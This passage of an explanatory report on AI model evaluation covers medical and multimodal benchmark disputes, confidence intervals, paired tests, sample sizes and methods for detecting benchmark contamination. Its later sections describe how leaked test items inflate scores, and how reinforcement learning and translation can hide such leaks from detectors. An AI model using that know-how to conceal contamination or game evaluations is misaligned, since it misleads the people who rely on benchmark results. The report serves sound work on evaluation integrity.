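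The method in *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works on any model. The model chooses between short chains of events, only one of which both fits the picture and makes sense. On the simpler image questions, the best model chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 88% for people. The answers are easy to mark, but a model can recognise a sound explanation without having used one. The video results also look odd, because five models scored exactly 0% on the hardest questions, where guessing among five options would earn 20%. The way items were selected or answers were read may have affected the scores.

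For the chest X-rays, it would be more informative to ask the model to mark the finding, compare its mark with a radiologist's, and then cover that area as Lotfinia and colleagues did.

### General models against clinical tools

A dispute in June 2026 shows how much results can depend on how answers are marked. In *Nature Medicine*, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, compared three general models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models, which CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* lists as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did better in all three parts of the study. The scores here come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

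| Test | Marking | General models | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MedQA exam questions | Official answer | Up to 97.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| 500 HealthBench items | Rubric, applied by models | 77.0% to 88.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| 100 real clinical queries | Physicians' ratings | Ahead | Behind | Behind |

Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer to the real queries for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the researchers added this part of the study after peer reviewers criticised the other two.

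OpenEvidence called for a retraction. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes the company's argument that general models "have seen the questions–and answers". The company also complained that one of its HealthBench answers had lost 20% for not using a particular email header. It accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the results, and the researchers had published only a sample of the real queries.

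The contamination objection is strongest for MedQA, an old public set of questions with fixed answers. It also weakens OpenEvidence's own announcement, the year before, of a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. To benefit from contamination on HealthBench, a model would need to have learned what the rubrics reward, which is possible because they are public. GPT-5.2's lead there may be partly due to OpenAI having made both the model and the benchmark.

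The panel of three models that scored the answers may also have introduced bias. If the judges came from the same families as the three general models, each general model would have had one judge likely to favour it, and the clinical tools would have had none. The largest bias that Pombal and colleagues found on HealthBench was 10 points. A bias of that size in one judge would add only about 3 points to a three-judge average, well below the smallest gap between a general model and OpenEvidence, which was 14.4 points.

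The physicians' ratings of the real queries are the best evidence in the study, because neither leaked answers nor model judges can easily explain them. But the ratings have other weaknesses. The queries came from a hospital's internal version of ChatGPT, so they are the kind of question that clinicians choose to ask a general model. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that overall ratings favour general models because they are more fluent.

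Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion later that month. They had physicians compare how OpenEvidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro and newer versions of GPT and Claude answered 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points, while the same difference for the general models ranged from −1.5 to −21. The researchers are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 149 completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence also led among those without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

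The study also included 187 HealthBench questions, and physicians preferred OpenEvidence on those too, by 14 points on accuracy. In the other study, which used a rubric to score answers to questions from the same benchmark, OpenEvidence came well behind all three general models. The rubric may not explain the different results, because the two studies also used different versions of GPT and Claude, different samples and different markers. One group of physicians with no tie to either side could test this by marking the same answers to the same HealthBench questions both by rubric and by preference.

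## Working out whether a difference is more than chance

Even perfect marking leaves some uncertainty in a score, because another set of equally good items would have given a slightly different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty, which few benchmark papers report, is the standard error. For an accuracy p on n items, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The illustrative X-ray score of 74% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 68% to 80%. If evaluators drew many sets of 200 items and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on all such items.

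The formula assumes that the items are independent random draws from the tasks the test is meant to represent. It accounts for chance in which items were drawn and, if the model's answers vary between runs, for chance in a single run. It doesn't account for wrong answer keys, shortcuts or a biased judge model, which distort a score however many items there are.

It also works badly on small benchmarks. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

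(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

### These items or all items like them

A score can measure a model's accuracy on the items in a test or on all items like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the test contains every item the model needs to handle, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with published questions (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025). A hospital needs generalised accuracy because it will use the model on patients who weren't in the test.

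If a model always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty. If its answers vary, averaging enough runs gives a precise figure. But more runs cannot remove the uncertainty in generalised accuracy that comes from the choice of items. The standard error above is meant for generalised accuracy, and NIST warns that using it for benchmark accuracy makes the intervals too wide. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark's items even when there is little evidence that they would differ on new ones.

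Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, as in item response theory, the probability of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Each language model has a fixed ability, while item difficulties are treated as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. Software estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulties from the answers. Averaging a language model's probability of a correct answer over the distribution of difficulties gives its generalised accuracy.

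The researchers tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the mixed model gave accuracies similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower intervals. Averaging several runs of each item, without a mixed model, gave intervals with widths between the two. The chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels did not predict well which questions the models would fail.

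The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and the statistical model is easy to set up wrongly. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) first fitted one with a term for each subject but none for individual questions. Adding the question term reduced the standard error of a difference between language models from 1.57 to 1.30 points. For two or three language models, comparing results question by question is simpler and gives almost the same precision (1.28 points in that study). Neither method corrects for questions that don't represent the work being evaluated.

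### Did the ranks really change after B-Clean?

When *MIRAGE* removed every question that any of its three models could answer without the image, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two benchmarks. If two models' scores have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, and nothing more is known about their answers, the standard error of the difference between the scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1's lead | Standard error of the lead |
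|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, full | 1,730 | 76.0% | 68.0% | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| MMMU-Pro, cleaned | 428 | 67.1% | 68.2% | −1.1 | 3.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, full | 2,000 | 65.5% | 65.9% | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, cleaned | 514 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 2.0 | 3.1 |

A difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only GPT-5.1's lead on the full MMMU-Pro is that large. The differences behind both new rankings are well within what chance could produce, and on MedXpertQA-MM the models were already level before the cleaning.

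GPT-5.1's loss of its lead on MMMU-Pro is probably not due to chance, though. Its lead on the 1,302 deleted items, inferred from the scores, was about 11 points, which is 12 points better than its margin on the remaining items. That difference is 3.4 times its standard error. GPT-5.1 may have gained more from clues in the text, or the deleted items may have suited it for some other reason.

These standard errors are too large, because both models answered the same items and tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this. If only the first model is right on b items and only the second is right on c items, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

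√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. The paired calculation needs each model's mark on every item, but only averages were published. Wang, who works at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, the standard errors of the gaps on the two cleaned benchmarks would be about 2.3 and 2.2 points, still larger than the gaps themselves.

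The published scores are enough to work out the strongest possible evidence for each change of rank. McNemar's exact test uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro got five more items right than GPT-5.1 (292 against 287). The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the models disagreed on only five items. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Any further disagreement would weaken the evidence, so this change of rank can't be significant whatever the item-level results are.

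GPT-5.1 led by ten items on MedXpertQA-MM, a difference that would be significant only if the models disagreed on 20 or fewer of the 514 items. Wang's rule suggests they disagreed on about 120. Item-level marks would probably confirm that this result is also a tie, and could show whether the disagreements were concentrated in one subject.

### Several questions about one patient

Benchmarks often ask several questions about the same image or patient. One test set in *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays, has 135,754 items from 59,173 X-ray studies. If an image is blurred, a model may get every question about it wrong, so four questions about one image provide less information than four questions about four different images.

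Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this by treating each group of related items as a cluster. For every two items in a cluster, the method multiplies how far each mark is from the average. The sum of these products, counting each pair in both orders, is S, and the corrected standard error is

√(SE² + S/n²)

If the marks within a cluster tend to agree, S is positive and the standard error rises. On DROP, a set of 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

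When all clusters have m items and the correlation between marks in a cluster is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the 200 X-ray items were four questions about each of 50 patients, with a correlation of 0.5. The standard error would rise from 3.1 to 4.9 points. With a correlation of 1, the test would be only as precise as one with 50 independent items.

Resampling gives a similar answer without a formula. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), which tests decisions based on patients' records over time, drew patients at random with replacement, kept all of each patient's cases, and recalculated the accuracy. Repeating this many times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The same procedure works for the difference between two models. With few patients, however, either method can give intervals that are too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues'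 simulations, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was reliable at every sample size.

### Repeating the run

Part of the uncertainty comes from the model answering the same item differently each time. If each item is run K times, the standard error of the average becomes

√((variance between items + variance between runs / K) / n)

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Running each item twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

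The gain from averaging can be larger in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between items cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator neither pairs nor averages. Either step alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may differ for essays or reports.

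Repeated runs on the same questions don't count as extra items. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) collected 600 responses to 60 Italian clinical questions and correctly calculated its confidence interval from the 60 question averages. Treating the responses as 600 independent items could have made the standard error about three times too small.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. It changes the behaviour under test, and Miller shows that it can turn variation between runs into variation between items, which averaging repeated runs can't reduce.

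Repeated runs also show whether failures are predictable. Princeton University's researchers run each task five times, because one agent may always fail the same tasks, which users can learn to avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails at random. NIST found a milder version of this difference between two kinds of task in BIG-Bench Hard. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging logical arguments, but their answers to each table question were more consistent across runs.

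### How many items a comparison needs

Before paying experts to write items, an evaluator should decide what difference would matter. The number of items needed to detect a difference δ is, in a simplified form of Miller's formula,

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on one item. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The table applies the formula to a 5-point difference between models with accuracies near 74%. It uses Wang's rule for the paired designs and assumes that two-thirds of the paired variance comes from differences between runs.

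| Design | V | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model, one run | 0.385 | about 1,210 per model |
| Same items, one run | 0.192 | about 600 |
| Same items, average of five runs | 0.090 | about 280 |

MicroVQA's biologists spent 30 to 40 minutes on each item. At that rate, writing 600 items would take 300 to 400 hours, before any checking. Extra runs are usually much cheaper than extra expert time, so they are the obvious place to start.

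With only 100 items, the smallest difference the evaluator could reliably detect is about 12 points with one run, or 8 with five. That is too large for ranking good models, but 100 items can still show whether a model falls short of a required accuracy. If a model gets 74 of 100 right, the Wilson interval is 65% to 82%, which rules out a required accuracy of 90%. Setting such a requirement in advance is better than hoping that the models differ widely. The 100 items should come from 100 different patients, and every model should answer all of them. Wang also suggests recording more than a single right or wrong for each hard item. In radiology, that could mean marking the finding, its location and the advice separately, though these marks would still form one cluster per patient.

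Combining small tests makes it easier to detect an overall difference. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) used 100 items from each of four medical benchmarks. Under the same assumptions, one run could detect a difference as small as 6 points in the average over all 400 items, but no smaller than 12 points on a single benchmark.

A test that finds no difference needs the same scrutiny. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 171 image questions from Spain's exam for specialist medical training. They report that removing or swapping the images left accuracy unchanged. If removing the images changed the marks on 20% of the questions, in one direction or the other, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 3.4 percentage points, and the test would miss a true 5-point loss about two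 times in three. The result makes a large benefit from the images unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

### Testing many subgroups at once

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. With a threshold of 0.05, one test in 20 gives a false alarm when no real difference exists. Someone who compares two equally good models in each of MMMU's 30 subjects has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent.

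Comparing many models makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, and testing all six pairs produced at least one such false alarm 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

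Some corrections are less strict than Bonferroni. Suppose five subgroups give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.2. Bonferroni compares them all with 0.01, so only the smallest counts as significant. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It counts two as significant and still keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method counts four, because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. That is reasonable when looking for weaknesses to investigate, but Holm's method is safer for a claim that a model works equally well for every group of patients.

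The evaluator should choose the main subgroups before seeing any results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to its main tests and labels the rest exploratory. For the collapsed-lung test, the main subgroups could be the two hospitals and the types of X-ray machine. Any other pattern would need checking on new scans.

Sometimes it is better to test the subgroups together. For example, *MIRAGE*'s instruction to guess lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, raised it in five and left it unchanged in two. With about 58 items per subject, few of these differences would be strong evidence on their own. But if the instruction made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 5 would occur about once in 1,000 times.

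## Checking whether the answers were in the training data

A score difference far too large to be due to chance can still come from leaked answers. If a model saw 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items in training, extra runs only measure the inflated score more precisely. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so most checks look for signs in the model's behaviour that it saw the items. Answers that an agent finds during a run are a separate problem and need different remedies.

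### Four routes into the training data

Angulo and colleagues classify training leaks by what the training data contain. An invented test item illustrates the differences between these types. The test-taker sees a family history and an X-ray of a child's hand with unusually short fingers, and must choose which of four genes is the most likely cause, given what doctors knew in 2023. The item's author worked from a case report published that year, and a laboratory identified the gene in 2025. The item itself has never been online.

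| What leaks | What the training data contain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The item | The question and answer, perhaps reworded or translated | Keep the items private |
| The source document | The 2023 case report | Use unpublished records, or ask questions that combine several sources |
| The later outcome | The 2025 paper that names the gene | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ended |
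| The shared pattern | Many similar questions in which short fingers go with the same gene | Change details that shouldn't affect the answer, and compare the scores |

Keeping the benchmark private only prevents the model from learning the answer from the benchmark item itself. The model could still have learned it from the case report, the 2025 paper or the similar questions, which were all public. The other remedies are also incomplete. If the author uses an unpublished record instead of the case report, the model could still have learned the gene from the 2025 paper. If the author chooses a case that nobody had solved when training ended, the model can still pick the gene usually associated with short fingers.

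Angulo and colleagues distinguish a leaked item from a leaked source by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. It would have kept a translated copy of the question (a leaked item) off a forum, but not the case report (a leaked source) out of a journal. They consider leaked sources endemic in fields such as clinical genomics, law and cybersecurity, where facts must be on public record before anyone can use them in a test.

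Whether prior exposure counts as contamination depends on the ability being tested. A model that has read the case report a question is based on has an unfair advantage if the test is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar patients, but not if it is meant to measure medical knowledge.

### What each check needs

| Check | Access | What it measures | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
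| Word overlap | Training data | Runs of shared words | Stock phrases and quotations | Paraphrases and translations |
| Embedding search | Training data | Similarity of meaning | Ordinary teaching material | Duplicates outside the closest matches |
| Membership test | Token probabilities | How little an item surprises the model | Predictable text | Items seen only once or twice |
| Order test | Token probabilities | Preference for the published order | A file sorted by topic | Items that leaked one at a time |
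| Completion probe | Replies | Missing text that the model supplies | Text that is easy to guess | Memories that the prompt fails to bring out |
| Canary string | Replies | Whether the model knows a unique code | Pages that quote the code without the items | Copies without the code |
| Reworded items | Replies | Fall in accuracy | Harder wording | Leaked knowledge that works for both versions |

### Searching the training data

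The oldest check looks for runs of text that appear in both an item and the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Both versions take little compute, but they can miss paraphrased items.

Embedding search compares texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the initial text, about 260 GB in total. For each benchmark item, they took the closest texts and used a judge model to check whether any was a semantic duplicate, meaning a text containing the same task in other words or a broader task that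 includes it.

They found duplicates for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No single published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

The 76% and 100% figures are less certain than they look. When checked against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. With 100 candidates per item, that error rate would produce at least one false duplicate for more than 99% of items. A stronger judge rechecked the accepted pairs, but if 0.5% of unrelated pairs passed both judges, 39% of items would still have at least one false duplicate. The first judge also made the opposite error, missing 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task included the other. A safer figure for CodeForces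 is 28%, the share of problems whose single closest text was a duplicate.

For MBPP, it is also unclear whether a duplicate counts as a leak. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training text is another programmer's function for doing this, which is the kind of example people learn to program from.

The same search also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, was in Olmo 3's training data word for word. Olmo's developers had run their own filter and reported scores on ZebraLogic. They have since fixed the error. A simple overlap check is therefore still worth running, provided someone confirms that it covered every stage of training.

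*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) offers a compromise, a fast search for word sequences that also accepts similar words. It lists 36 benchmark items that only this softer search flagged, with a human verdict on each. One was a multiple-choice question on inherited diseases, with options including cystic fibrosis and Huntington disease. The reviewers judged it semantic contamination.

### Tests that use token probabilities

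A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. Most such tests rely on the fact that models find familiar text less surprising. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, give the formula for a widely used score, Min-K%++:

score = average of (log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ over the K% least probable tokens

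Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities the model gives to all possible tokens at that point. The score focuses on the most surprising words because even unseen text consists mostly of predictable ones. A high score suggests the model was trained on the text.

Researchers usually judge these tests by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Even a test with an AUROC of 75% is of limited use for deciding whether an individual item was seen. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items leaked, and the scores of seen and unseen items form bell curves of equal width. With such a test, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of clean items would catch about 19 leaked items and flag 95 clean ones, so five out of six flagged items would be clean.

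Membership tests often perform worse in practice. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, reviews earlier experiments on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. When the seen and unseen texts came from the same source, the tests did barely better than chance. Better results often came from comparing texts written before and after a model's training. Such texts differ in topic and style, so a classifier that never used the model could also tell them apart.

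Braun tried to avoid this problem with a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and corrects for differences between the texts. One test on a real model gave a p-value of 0.0075, apparently strong evidence of contamination. But the correction was an estimate, and including its uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reports no verdict on whether the model was contaminated.

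Weak scores are more useful when evaluators combine them across many items. Liu and colleagues use them to select one set of probably clean items for several models. They compare each item's score with the scores of texts known to be in the training data, which gives a p-value for each model. An item passes only if its scores suggest that none of the models was trained on it. In a simulation with four models and a target of at most 10% contaminated items, 3.8% of the selected items were contaminated, compared with 37% when keeping the items that passed each model's separate test. The guarantee on the contamination rate requires known training texts that resemble the leaked items, which an outsider may struggle to find.

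The order test looks for a whole benchmark file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, observe that a model has no reason to prefer the published order of a set of unrelated items unless it has seen that order. They divide the file into groups of neighbouring items and calculate for each group

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

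They then use a t-test to check whether the average of s is above zero. At the usual threshold, this test should wrongly flag about 5% of clean models.

This holds only if the items are exchangeable, meaning any order was equally likely before publication. If a file of chest X-ray questions is sorted by diagnosis, or keeps each patient's questions together, a model that was not trained on it may also assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones. Builders can prevent this by shuffling the items once before release.

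To try out their test, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and benchmark files of about 1,000 items. The test reliably detected files that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of contamination in four public models. But as Braun points out, the test can't detect paraphrases, files in a different format or items that leaked one at a time, so a negative result rules out little.

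### Asking the model to complete an item

If a provider returns only text, an evaluator can hide part of an item and ask the model to supply it. The hidden part is often a wrong answer option, because knowing the subject shouldn't reveal which wrong answers the author chose. The evaluator then measures the share of hidden options that the model reproduces. Some options are easy to guess, though. If three options for the invented chest X-ray item are air around the right lung, fluid around the right lung and nothing abnormal, a model can guess "air around the left lung" by symmetry. The evaluator can estimate how often guessing succeeds by running the same test on newly written items.

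A canary string is a long random code that builders put in every file of a benchmark so that developers can remove those files from their training data. An evaluator can also ask the model to complete the code. With 32 hexadecimal digits there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a correct completion can't be luck. But it doesn't prove that the items leaked, because a web page may have quoted the code without them. Builders have to add the code before publication, so it can't help with older benchmarks that were published without one. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for published files.

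Rewording tests whether a high score depends on details that shouldn't matter. For the X-ray item, an evaluator might change the patient's age from 22 to 23 and reorder the sentences. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing all the changes before scoring and publishing both results with confidence intervals. They treat a drop in score larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model relies on a pattern. New wording can be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. And if a model has learned from its training data that this patient has air around the left lung, the new wording may not affect its answer.

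### OpenAI's probe for memorised fixes

In February 2026 OpenAI used a more elaborate completion probe on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the ID, description, tests and official fix for each task. GPT-5 then prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns, adapting its prompts to their replies. It could also write the opening words of the other model's answer.

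After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 knew the answers, another judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Researchers then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

In the most striking example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID, which contains the project's name and a number, and reproduced details of the description and the change to the rule for valid usernames. GPT-5.2 was given part of a description about a missing username and produced the official fix, including a check for a missing password, which wasn't in the text it was given.

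The Claude example is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced several lines of code, including a comment, that the official fix had deleted from the astronomy library Astropy. Those lines were in the public project before the fix, and a model taking the test receives them with the task. Reproducing them shows that the model had memorised some of Astropy's code, but not that it would have failed the task without having memorised it.

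These examples don't show how much memorisation affected any score. The probe gave the models hints and repeated attempts they don't get in a normal run, and a model may have memorised a fix it could have written anyway. The probe can also miss memorised material that doesn't surface within 15 turns. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorised.

Another case involves a Django task that requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter had probably appeared around version 4.1. That information could have come from the project's release notes, so it may be a leaked source or outcome rather than a leaked item. If GPT-5.2 relied on memory for all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks it solved, those tasks alone would have added 6.2 points to its score.

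The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Keeping benchmark files private would not have prevented many of these leaks, because the fixes were already public in the projects themselves.

### When images leak too

The text of a test item can leak into a vision-language model's training data before the model learns to process images, or the image and question can leak together during later training. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents MM-Detect, a set of tests for both cases.

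For multiple-choice items, researchers shuffle the options and measure the change in accuracy. For captions, they translate the caption into Chinese and back, hide a keyword in each version, and compare how often the model fills the gap correctly. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the back-translated version.

One check of the shuffling test added 1,340 ScienceQA test items to a model's training data, which raised its accuracy from 61% to about 70%. Shuffling the answer options then lowered its accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while the accuracy of a model trained without those items hardly changed. The test therefore detected the leak, but the drop was at most about a third of the inflation.

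The results for existing models are much harder to interpret. Song and colleagues count a 0.2-point fall in accuracy as minor leakage, but that is about three answers out of 1,340. On another benchmark, shuffling raised one model's accuracy by 5.2 points, which memorised positions can't explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall of 5.3 points on 2,000 ScienceQA training items is too large to be chance (standard error about 1.1), but models can also prefer certain positions for reasons other than leakage. In the caption test, the two largest falls were on Vintage, which the researchers had included because it was recent and should have leaked less.

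To test whether benchmark text had leaked into the training data before image training, Song and colleagues gave the underlying language models MMStar questions without the images and told them to say when they didn't know. Accuracy ranged from 3% to 25.6%, and the researchers interpret correct answers as signs of leakage. General knowledge and clues in the options are equally plausible explanations, since many models can answer image questions without seeing the image. The highest score is also close to chance. Across six language models, the scores did not closely match the vision-language models' sensitivity to shuffling (a correlation of 0.41).

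Changing the image gives a clearer signal. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, choose a different option as the right answer and have an image generator redraw the picture to match. In one example, the speed limit on a road sign changes from 35 to 45, while the road stays much the same. People then remove pictures that don't clearly support the new answer. The evaluator flags the model if its accuracy falls on the new pictures.

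The table shows results for one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on MMStar. Park and colleagues trained some copies of the model on the test items, either by adjusting the language model itself or by adding a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter.

| Training on the test items | Original images | Altered images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| One pass, adapter | 78.4% | 71.3% | −7.1 |
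| Three passes, adapter | 96.0% | 63.6% | −32.3 |
| Three passes, whole language model | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

The test also detected models trained on paraphrased questions. Three earlier methods, including one that replaces wrong options with unrelated ones, each missed some of the contaminated models.

The clean model gained 16 points because the redrawn images were easier, which makes the rule lenient. A model with a smaller leak could lose most of that gain and still not be flagged. A better test compares the model's change in score with that of models known to be clean, if any are available.

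A test closer to an accidental leak produced a much weaker result. Park and colleagues mixed the RealWorldQA benchmark into 665,000 other training examples and trained a model on them for one pass. Its accuracy fell by 1.8 points on the altered images, a difference of eight items out of 440, which could be chance. On the original images, it scored no better than a model that hadn't been trained on the benchmark, so the leak hadn't inflated its score.

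Swapping the image works as a test only when the answer depends on the image. A generated scan could contain subtle errors that a radiologist wouldn't accept, so using another patient's scan is safer. Accuracy can also fall because the new images are harder or the model follows the text, as the swapped NEJM images showed. A fall is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the original item was in the training data.

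### Training that hides the traces

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, make leaked benchmark questions harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions. They then tested whether ten detectors could distinguish that half from the other.

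At first, several detectors worked fairly well, and the best had an AUROC of 89%. Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on clean questions. After 156 training steps, several of the simpler detectors were close to chance. Scores were still inflated, with one contaminated model averaging 45.6% across the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a clean model that had the same further training.

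They trace much of the effect to clipping, a standard limit on how strongly each training step can change the model. When they removed it, detection hardly declined. Because many forms of reinforcement learning use clipping, developers could hide a leak without meaning to.

Leaks at the end of training were also hard to detect. When models that could already reason trained on leaked questions and solutions, one gained 12 points on average, but most detectors did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on the half of each benchmark they had not seen, so the detectors had no difference in confidence between the two halves to measure.

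Translating test questions hides leaks in a different way. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small open models on Arabic translations of test questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, then tested them in English.

| Model | English score without the Arabic test items | With all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama | 33.2% | 43.1% |
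| Gemma | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Min-K%++ did no better than chance at identifying the leaked items in English, and probes that hid a wrong option gave a clear signal mainly for Llama. The higher scores may not come entirely from leaked answers, because the clean models had less training overall and the study didn't include models trained on the same amount of unrelated Arabic questions.

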